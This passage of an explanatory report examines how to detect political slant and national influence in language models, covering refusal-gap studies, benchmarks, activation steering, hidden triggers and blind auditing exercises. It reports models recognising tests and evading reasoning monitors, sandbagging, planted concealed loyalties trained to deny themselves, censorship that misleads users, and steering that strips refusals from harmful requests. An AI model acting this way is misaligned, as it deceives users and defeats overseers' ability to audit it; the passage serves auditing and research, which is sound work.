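Subtracting within each model removes its general caution, because a model that refuses a fifth of all requests, whatever the topic, does so for both kinds. Subtracting between models removes whatever makes the sensitive requests riskier or harder for both models. The remaining difference comes from anything that affects only model A, and only on the sensitive requests. This could be a government's rules, but it could also be gaps in A's knowledge or its developer's own safety policy. The method also assumes that, without the influence, both models would have reacted equally to the extra risk. Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions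 about China served a similar purpose.

Gaps between refusal rates are also harder to interpret when the rates are near zero. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 40% to 44% are both four percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase. Testers should decide how they will measure the gap, for example in percentage points or as a ratio, before they see the results.

### The Oversight Board's study

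The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) used paired prompts to test ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in this research.

The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place they named four targets: an office, a particular leader, an institution and the government as a whole. They used two prompts to request critical material, a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. They used three more to request a yes-or-no opinion, and two to request text that justified violence or joked about it.

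The researchers sent each prompt five times in March 2026, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off those services' content filters, so the results describe the underlying models and not the apps most people use. Of 14,000 planned requests, 13,524 produced an answer. Software labelled the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample. A flyer that praised its target instead of criticising it counted as a refusal, so the results include one form of evasion that a count of explicit refusals would miss.

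On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The rates varied widely between models, as these eight examples show.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
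| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The developer's nationality doesn't explain this pattern. The two DeepSeek models had slightly smaller gaps than Llama, and two Google models behaved completely differently from each other. The laws don't fully explain it either. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer against Cambodia's king but wrote all five against Turkey's president, although both countries enforce laws against such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has no such restrictions, but 7.5% of those about the other permissive places.

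Results on the opinion questions were more mixed. The models declined 41% of them for each group of places. When they did answer, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers that saw no good reason to protest in restrictive places, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places, so many of these answers may express concern for the protester. Answers about whether a government had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models refused almost all requests involving violence, 92% for restrictive places and 94% for permissive ones.

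DeepSeek's answers about China were an exception. V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of the opinions it gave, and R1-0528 did so in 84% of its 56. R1-0528 favoured the Turkish authorities only 2% of the time. Refusals alone would not clearly distinguish these models from Llama.

The Oversight Board declines to name a cause. Its researchers saw only the models' outputs and suggest that training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions could all have contributed. They also warn against trusting the reasons the models gave. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it couldn't make protest flyers against any world leader, but it made one against Donald Trump every time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, adds that the study does not show that Beijing deliberately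 manipulated the American companies.

The Board argues that such refusals could affect people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompts did not test this case. The flyer request said there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that whoever handed out the flyer there might go to prison. An Australian internet address would not correct that assumption unless the model could see it. A better test would use two prompts requesting the same flyer against the same king, one for a protest in Bangkok and one for a protest in Brisbane. If the model still refused the Brisbane version, danger to local protesters would be a much weaker explanation.

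### How many prompts a test needs

A small test can miss a real gap or find one by chance. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and want an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of detecting a gap of a chosen size. For two groups of independent requests with refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

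The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the Board's rates of 34% and 14%, the expression in square brackets is 0.345 and the squared gap is 0.04, so n is about 68. To distinguish 19% from 14%, a tester needs about 860 requests in each group, because the gap is a quarter as large and its square is one sixteenth as large. A difference-in-differences needs about twice as many requests in each of its four groups to detect a difference of the same size, because chance affects four rates instead of two.

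The formula assumes that each request provides new information, but repeating a prompt often doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against King Charles. In each case, the last four answers added almost nothing to the first. Repeats are useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary, but they can't show how it would respond to a differently worded request.

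If each prompt gets m answers, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then N answers carry about as much information as N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For each model, the Board had 40 distinct requests for critical material about restrictive places, and at most 200 answers. With a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure, 200 answers are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. That is too few to reliably detect a 20-point gap in a single model, but more than enough to detect Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43-point gap, which takes only about 16.

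The 40 prompts also share two templates and five countries, and adding prompts about Thailand reveals nothing about Vietnam. The Oversight Board's statistics allowed for differences between models, countries and targets, so its estimate has a wide margin of error. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by other answers) were 8.63 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.10. This ratio compares requests to the same model. The overall refusal rates of 34% and 14% give an odds ratio of only about 3.2, partly because they include models that never refused.

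### Four meanings of "unbiased"

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but measuring slant in an answer requires a standard for what the answer should have been. Four benchmarks use different standards. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gives the same analysis when two countries swap roles. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tests whether a model gives the same verdict on a sentence whichever name appears in it. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) compares a model's view of a country with that country's votes in the United Nations Security Council. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) requires a model to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty.

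| Benchmark | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Abboud and colleagues | 5,600 prompt pairs, seven open-weight models | Every model treated rival countries less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | 1.9 billion data points, 16 open-weight models, three languages | Models favoured Western countries and companies |
| Choi and colleagues | 722 Security Council records, four older or smaller models | Models mostly leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France |
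| Ko | Ten questions in two languages, 17 models | Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got full marks; all six Chinese models failed |

Abboud and colleagues gave models invented accounts of war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. A judging model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. Rival pairs, such as Russia and Ukraine, scored higher than control pairs, by margins ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers also measured how much answers changed when they reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping the countries changed answers by 1.24 points more than rewording did for rivals, and by 0.57 points more for controls. The difference of 0.67 is a better estimate of the effect of rivalry than the raw scores, which mostly reflect ordinary inconsistency.

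Equal treatment isn't always right, though. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of rival pairs. This difference could reflect political training, but one country may be much more likely to invade than the other. Asking the model to accept the scenario as hypothetical reduced its score. A model can also score well by being uniformly unhelpful, as GPT-OSS-120B partly did by refusing both versions.

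Elbouanani and colleagues avoided the problem of plausibility by putting the evidence in the sentence. If a sentence reports that a country's funding promises collapsed when partners checked them, the country wasn't credible, whether it was Sweden or Algeria. The models' verdicts still changed with the country's name. Sweden scored 0.62 standard deviations above the average country, while North Korea scored 1.26 below it. The models also favored the West when prompted in Chinese and Russian, and China and Russia scored lower in their own languages than in English.

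The apparent contradiction with Waight and colleagues, who found friendlier answers about China in Chinese, may arise because the two studies measured different things. The first had open-weight models label short sentences, while Waight and colleagues mainly compared answers that commercial models wrote freely. A model's labels could reflect the West's reputation while its essays repeat Chinese official wording. The first study's enormous sample doesn't settle this, because labeling more short sentences can't show how a model writes.

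A standard based on countries' real conduct also has problems. To rank the Security Council's five permanent members on each subject, Choi and colleagues scored their votes on draft resolutions that failed. They added half a point for a vote in favour and subtracted a full point for a vote against, with adjustments for countries that had proposed the drafts, and used a language model to sort the resolutions by subject. These scores put China first on human rights and the United States last, so a model that ranks China below first counts as biased against it. Voting for human rights resolutions is very different from respecting human rights at home, so this part of the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model is right.

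The vote-prediction test is sounder because it compares each prediction with the country's actual vote. Across 66 failed drafts, all four models predicted that the United States, Britain and France would be more supportive than they were. GPT-4o-mini predicted that China would be much more opposed than it was, while the other three predicted that it would be somewhat more supportive.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the test's passing answer matches the Taiwanese government's position. An answer that called the island's status disputed without acknowledging its sovereignty would fail. The test can still measure how far a model departs from Taiwan's position, but a Chinese official could write an equally clear test with the opposite answers. Ko also used Claude as a research assistant while testing Claude models.

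Ko tested each model on only ten questions, so most of the gaps between languages are too small to interpret. Ko counts 15 of 17 models as inconsistent between languages, but the paper's results show a difference for only 12, often of a single question. The largest gap is DeepSeek Chat's, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that its developer may have deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners, while conceding that this is speculative. The paper's test gives a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but it relies on an approximation that works badly for so few questions. Four questions changed result between languages, all in the same direction, and the exact probability of such a one-sided split by chance is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125. The Chinese prompts also used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, so the results don't show what a reader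 in Beijing would get.

No standard is neutral on every question. Swapping country names in a question works well when the correct answer shouldn't depend on the country, but checking answers against the historical record is better when countries behaved differently. For disputes over sovereignty, a tester can report how close each answer comes to each side's position without declaring either one correct.

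### Judging models with their own slant

Reading thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so most researchers use another language model as a judge to score them. Any bias the judge has towards a country can look like bias in the model under test. Abboud and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge and checked it in several ways. A Chinese judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.52 to 2.17 points higher for rival pairs but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than a single score from one judge, which means little on its own.

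The researchers also hid the countries' names from the judge. This lowered the scores for rival pairs by only 0.20 points more than those for fictional pairs. That difference is small compared with the 2.11-point gap for Qwen3.5-122B, but less so compared with the 0.50-point gap for Gemma 4. Hiding names can't remove every clue to the countries' identities from a long answer, and two judges trained on similar text may share a bias. On a random sample, Claude agreed with two human readers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Human readers have national loyalties, so a study of a border dispute should recruit them from both sides.

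### Updates and recognised tests

A test result applies to one version of a model on one date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) announced an update to the two models, which kept their names. A tester who had recorded only "GPT-6 Sol" could not tell afterwards which version had answered. Even careful reports can be unclear about the version tested. The Oversight Board's text refers to "Claude Sonnet 4", but its list of models shows that it tested Sonnet 4.5. A company can also change a system prompt or filter without telling anyone.

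Companies' own figures can change too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had quietly raised some of its published scores for GPT-6 Astra. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the model's documentation didn't give the number of items in one test of false statements. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a difference between scores might be due to chance.

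A harder problem is that models can recognise tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the Board's ten models, often did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

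These findings come from safety tests, and there is no public evidence that a model has changed its political answers because it recognised a test. But work by Højmark and colleagues on graders makes it plausible. A model that adjusted its answers to appear even-handed would reduce the gap between paired prompts during a test. A finding of no slant is therefore weaker evidence than a finding of slant, unless the model adjusts its answers to suit a tester who seems to want slant.

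Artificial prompts are easier to recognise as tests, such as a demand for a one-word verdict on a president or a prompt about a war crime in an invented town called Eastville. Testers can instead use questions that real people asked, as Waight and colleagues did, or place the sensitive request inside an ordinary task such as editing a newsletter. They can also ask each question in both an obviously artificial form and a natural one. If the gap between countries is larger in the natural form, the model may be behaving differently when tested, although the change in wording could also affect the answers.

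### Repeating the same test on fixed dates

Most studies test a model once. Running the same prompts on the same products every month would show when an answer changed. Investigators could then compare that date with the dates of laws, contracts and updates. Monthly tests would provide the before-and-after comparison that is missing for the American order on "woke AI".

Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies release new versions for many reasons. If refusals about one government rise in one company's model but not in its competitors' models, world events are an unlikely cause. An update that makes a model more cautious about everything should also raise refusals on the plain prompts, while an instruction about one subject should mostly affect that subject.

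Regular testing also produces false alarms. A programme that checks 100 subjects every month at the 5% level will flag about five of them each month even if nothing has changed. Retesting each flagged subject with new prompts would reduce this to about one false alarm every four months, provided the two tests are independent.

A programme could publish some of its prompts at once and the rest when it retires them, to balance secrecy against outside checks. It should also keep the complete answers, with the date, exact model version and settings, so that others can score them again with a better judge. Anyone can run downloaded weights years later, but outsiders can't test a model that runs only on a company's servers once the company withdraws it.

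## Inspecting weights and looking for hidden triggers

Outside tests can miss behaviour that depends on a circumstance nobody thought to try. People who have the weights can run a model without its filters, read its activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt), and change those numbers to see how the answer changes. Checkpoints, versions saved at different points in training, help show when a behaviour appeared, and training data can show where it may have come from. Many developers publish weights, but few publish checkpoints or post-training data.

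### Comparing a model before and after post-training

The simplest comparison is to give the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. If both describe a disputed event in a government's terms, pretraining may be enough to explain the slant. If only the post-trained version does, later training probably introduced it, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1-0528. Testers have to phrase the question for the base model as text to continue, such as the opening of an encyclopedia entry.

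Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after extra training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which an AI agent did this and identified the subject of the training much better than methods that only questioned the model. But the extra training was narrow, whereas ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects and probably leaves fainter traces.

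The base version isn't always available, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared unrelated models. The researchers trained a program to break down the activations of two models into recurring patterns, called features, and reserved some features for only one model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made the model produce propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful.

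Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect. The Llama result is therefore weaker evidence of slant in ordinary use, because a feature that produces slant when researchers amplify it may do little otherwise. The American feature also appeared in only four of five runs of the method, while the Chinese feature appeared in all five.

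Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features, but not the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. It more likely reflects law or commercial interest than politics. Most features that the method assigned to a single model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers make no claim about where any of them came from.

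### Finding and altering a political direction

A simpler method looks for one direction, meaning one pattern of change in the activations. Researchers average a model's activations over politically sensitive prompts, do the same for similar ordinary prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. If h is the model's activation at some layer and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can alter the activation like this:

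h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The term h · v measures how strongly the direction v is present in the activation h. Setting α to 1 removes the direction, and a larger α pushes the activation the opposite way. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that at α = 2, Qwen3-8B still refused most of the sensitive questions it normally refused. It stopped refusing at α = 8 and became incoherent at α = 20.

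Finding a direction proves little by itself. Frank trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of nine open-weight models. The probes perfectly separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones, but they also perfectly separated food prompts from technology prompts, and even prompts labelled at random. In a harder test, probes trained on five sensitive subjects and tested on a sixth were 94% to 100% accurate in eight models, including 99% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A model's activations can therefore distinguish subjects that are politically sensitive for China even if the model has had no Chinese political training.

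Altering the direction is a better test, because it can show that the direction affects the answer. Doing so ended the refusals in models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Microsoft, while altering unrelated directions, such as formality, had little effect. But human graders rated 17 of 32 altered answers accurate, only slightly more than the 15 of 32 unaltered ones. Only 1% of Qwen3-8B's altered answers were accurate, and 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that Qwen's knowledge of these events is entangled with its censorship. However, the answers came from several values of α, and the highest values may simply have damaged the model.

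Frank also checked whether political refusals use the same direction as ordinary safety refusals. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Between the political and safety directions, it was close to 0 in four of five models. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B it reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set. Small samples were misleading. For the Chinese model Yi, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs.

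If a developer had trained political refusals separately from safety, we would expect the model to have a separate political direction. But Yi also has one, even though it almost never refuses political questions. Larger models may not have a single political direction. *Refusal Steering* (2025) changed political refusals in the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B without retraining it, and reports that the signals were spread over many dimensions, mostly in deeper layers.

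The method also works on refusals that have nothing to do with politics, so finding a direction that controls a refusal doesn't show who wanted the refusal or why. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) built a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Steering Llama 3.1 8B away from this direction cut the average probability of refusing harmful requests from 92% to 11% on one benchmark. Steering the model toward it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 93%.

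But access to the weights can help rule out ignorance as an explanation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 sensitive Chinese topics. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones. They gave more facts when the researchers dropped the chat format and had them continue a text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply. A censored model could also label its own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored one. No method removed every falsehood. The researchers took their list of true facts from GPT-4.1-mini and checked it with Google's Gemini, so the standard of truth came from American models.

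### Tracing an answer to training examples

Someone with the training data can search it for the wording of a suspicious answer. GPT and Claude models have completed phrases from Chinese official media, which is the same kind of evidence, obtained without the data. But a match doesn't prove that the text caused the answer. Retraining the model without the suspected examples tests this directly, which is practical for small models and for post-training but rarely for pretraining.

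The training data may contain very few examples of censorship. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored answers to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan. If 30 censored answers were hidden among a million training examples, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 99.7% of the time, so an investigator would need to screen the whole set.

A language model can do that screening. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted harmful political conversations in training data and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning samples of it were. The model picked out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. The planted conversations were conspicuous because they encouraged extreme acts. A polite paragraph that calls Taiwan a Chinese province would be much harder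 to spot.

### Reading the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains a fact that the answer leaves out, a lack of knowledge can't explain the omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 topics that Chinese censors often target. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained many more keywords from the prompt than the answer did. However, reasoning usually repeats the question and is often longer than the answer, so measuring how much of the difference is due to censorship would require the same count on harmless topics.

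Missing reasoning can also be a clue. On some sensitive questions, models distilled from R1 end their reasoning as soon as it begins. Cyberey and Evans found a direction that controls this "thought suppression" and used it to restore the reasoning and get around the censorship. But skipping the reasoning may not cause the refusals. When *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) forced a 70-billion-parameter R1 model to skip it, the model refused only 3 of 100 requests.

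A model may also mislead users without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes on activations can catch deception of this kind, and Chinese political censorship is one of its tests. In that test, another language model labelled each answer as truthful or deceptive using only the question and final answer. The labels therefore show whether an answer misleads, not whether anyone intended it to.

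### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

A trigger is a word or circumstance that makes a model behave differently on an otherwise unchanged task. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, is the best-known search for political triggers. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights to avoid interference from outside filters. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, which described the user as, for example, a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

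R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time with no added description. For an industrial control system "based in Tibet" the figure was 27.2%, a relative rise of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. But this comparison changes both the place and the type of system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a *Washington Post* report that 22.8% of R1's code for control systems in general had flaws. If that figure comes from the same data as the other two, Tibet accounts for 4.4 points of the 8.2-point rise and the control system for the rest.

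Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers and 22.8% means 57. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. It would produce a gap as large as the one between 27.2% and the 19% baseline about 3% of the time. But among 120 comparisons with the baseline, about six would fall below the usual 5% limit by chance. Pooling all the prompts that mention Tibet would be a stronger test. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but doesn't give the calculations in its article.

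The refusals are much clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, R1 sometimes called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and then set out a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but its final answer was a one-line apology. No filter was present, so this refusal must have come from the weights. Political training is a likely cause, given China's ban on Falun Gong and R1's censorship of other subjects.

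### Sabotage, side effect or sensitivity to context

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for certain groups. An increase in insecure code from about 23% to 27% would also be ineffective sabotage, since most of the code would still be secure and other customers would get insecure code nearly as often.

CrowdStrike instead suggests a side effect of political training. In emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. R1 may have learned negative associations with Falun Gong or Uyghurs, and these may have affected the code it writes.

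Two other results make this explanation less certain. Code for the Islamic State was vulnerable most often, at 42.1%, and a model could learn to associate that group with harm from almost any country's text. The effects were also often stronger in a Llama model distilled from R1, although Naseh and colleagues found almost no refusals or stock answers in the distilled models. If political training caused the insecure code, it is odd that distillation preserved the code problem so much better than the censorship.

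The third explanation is that irrelevant context of any kind can affect code. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) shows how much relevant context matters. When the surrounding code included a safety check from a similar program, a model copied it and wrote secure code every time. With four other contexts, the model wrote code that worked but was open to attack. The paper also warns that security-themed text unrelated to the task may change the output.

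However, ordinary business context seems to do little harm. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral coding prompts with prompts set in eight sectors, such as nuclear power and banking. Automatic checkers flagged 14.0% of the neutral code and 11.4% of the sector code, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The study also included controls that the DeepSeek study could have used, such as two extra sectors where the researchers expected no effect and prompts that changed only the terminology. But it didn't test political triggers, and R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts.

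Uneven training data could have the same effect as a trigger. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* notes that a model is probably trained on far more good material from American programmers than from Tibetan ones. The table lists controls that would help tell the two explanations apart.

| Control | Result that would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Obscure but uncontroversial places and groups, such as Bhutan or a chess club | Equally bad code would point to general sensitivity to context or uneven data |
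| Groups that Western sources condemn but China does not | Equally bad code would point to a general association with harm |
| R1's base model, and R1-1776, the version retrained to remove censorship | Normal code from both would point to DeepSeek's political training |
| R1 with its political direction altered | Better code would link the flaws to the handling of political subjects |
| DeepSeek's training examples and internal instructions | Deliberately insecure code for these groups would show sabotage |

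One public attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's study failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes work by researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety. They found no effect, even with a prompt about a company that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. But their judge rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that share. The researchers also had no security background, and CrowdStrike had not published many details of its method.

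The 85% figure is far higher than the 19% CrowdStrike measured for the same model, or the 1.8% Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran measured with automatic checkers. When results depend this much on the tasks and the judge, a difference of four points can't support firm conclusions. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about insecure AI code. That is a good reason to ask for its full data, but not to dismiss a result that others could check on public weights.

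### Concealed loyalties

CrowdStrike could guess which triggers to test because the subjects that the Chinese government finds sensitive are well known. It would be harder to find a concealed loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or state while seeming to work normally. Such a model might give a ministry sound advice for years and slant it only in negotiations with one country. There is no public evidence that any deployed model has a concealed loyalty, but the experiments suggest that ordinary tests could miss one.

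Lamerton and Roger trained three Qwen models of different sizes to favour one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. With those users, the models encouraged harmful acts on the politician's behalf about 70% of the time. They almost never did so with other users or for other politicians. None of the five ways the researchers tried of questioning the models from outside found the loyalty if the auditor didn't know who benefited, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%.

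An auditor given exact details of what to look for can lead a model into behaviour it was never trained to show. When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the circumstances, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three models. But it also got similar answers in 70% of its audits of the smallest model before any loyalty training.

### Blind auditing exercises

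Researchers have tested auditors, both people and AI agents, by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

Later exercises were harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked a team to decide which of five models were deliberately hiding their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent investigate the models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested whether a planted quirk is easier to identify in a student model distilled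 from the suspect than in the suspect itself.

| Exercise | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | Questions only | 0 of 1 team |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Weights, but no further training; 160 hours of work | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Further training allowed; 80 more hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
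| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the most useful extra tool | 58.0% of runs |
| *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* | Three answers from the suspect model | 38% named the quirk at least partly |
| *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* | Three answers from the student model | 78% named the quirk at least partly |

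These rates aren't directly comparable. For example, the agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' exercise could make ten guesses, and the researchers who distilled the student models used their knowledge of the quirk to choose which checkpoint to test.

Access to the weights helped less than the first exercise suggests. The agent's best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, which didn't require activations. On the models that were hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had trained those models on examples of the behaviour and then trained them not to admit it. A developer could do the same to hide a loyalty.

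False alarms are as serious a problem as missed loyalties. In the first phase, Taylor and colleagues' team wrongly accused all three harmless models, partly because the opposing team had given the models odd habits such as double negatives. Under two of the prompts in the distillation study, the auditor reported a quirk in about half of its checks on a model that had none. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely cleared the model. If one model in 20 had a concealed loyalty, and an audit caught 80% of those but also flagged half of the innocent models, only about one accusation in 13 would be correct.

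A failed search is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours. The auditors in these exercises had two advantages that an investigator of a real model lacks. They knew there might be something to find, and the planted behaviours came from narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developed gradually.

Outsiders can only question closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.5, and that kind of audit failed to detect the planted political loyalty. Most published work on political mechanisms inside models therefore concerns Chinese models with public weights and a few small American ones. The lack of similar findings about the leading American models is almost no evidence of whether they contain such mechanisms.

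## Telling national influence from a safety decision

Tests can show that a model treats one government more gently than another, and access to the weights can sometimes show where in the model the difference arises. Neither shows whether anyone wanted the difference, or why. Safety and national interests often overlap, especially in national security, so a government can benefit from a restriction that was adopted for safety. Investigators therefore need to find out what the restriction responds to and what would end it.

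### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we would expect to see if only one motive were at work.

| Question | Safety decision | National interest | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides how strict the restriction is? | The size of the possible harm, whoever suffers it | What would weaken or embarrass the state | What would cost the company money |
| Does it treat equal cases in friendly and rival countries alike? | Yes | No, it favours the home country and its friends | Only where the company has no sales to protect |
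| What came before it? | A published policy or a test result | An order, a request or a contract term | A complaint from a customer, advertiser or owner |
| Do equally capable rival models face it? | Yes | Only those the government can or wants to reach | Often not |
| Does it end when someone fixes the hazard? | Yes | Only if it has also served the state's aim | Only if it no longer pays |

Judging whether a restriction matches the size of the harm requires a measure of harm that ignores who benefits. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed such a measure for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The nationality of the attacker or victim isn't part of the score. There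 is no comparable scale for the harm done by a political leaflet.

The order of events can mislead. A company may write a policy before any official contacts it because it expects the call, and an official may contact a company simply to warn it about a real danger.

Comparing rival models is a better test of government orders than of companies' own policies. Companies differ in how cautious they are, so a refusal by only one model may still be a sincere safety decision. A government has less excuse for treating equal hazards differently. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that if national security justified the June export controls, the government should have applied them consistently across the industry. The same applies to the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Government lawyers told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon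 can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but that is true of every company's models.

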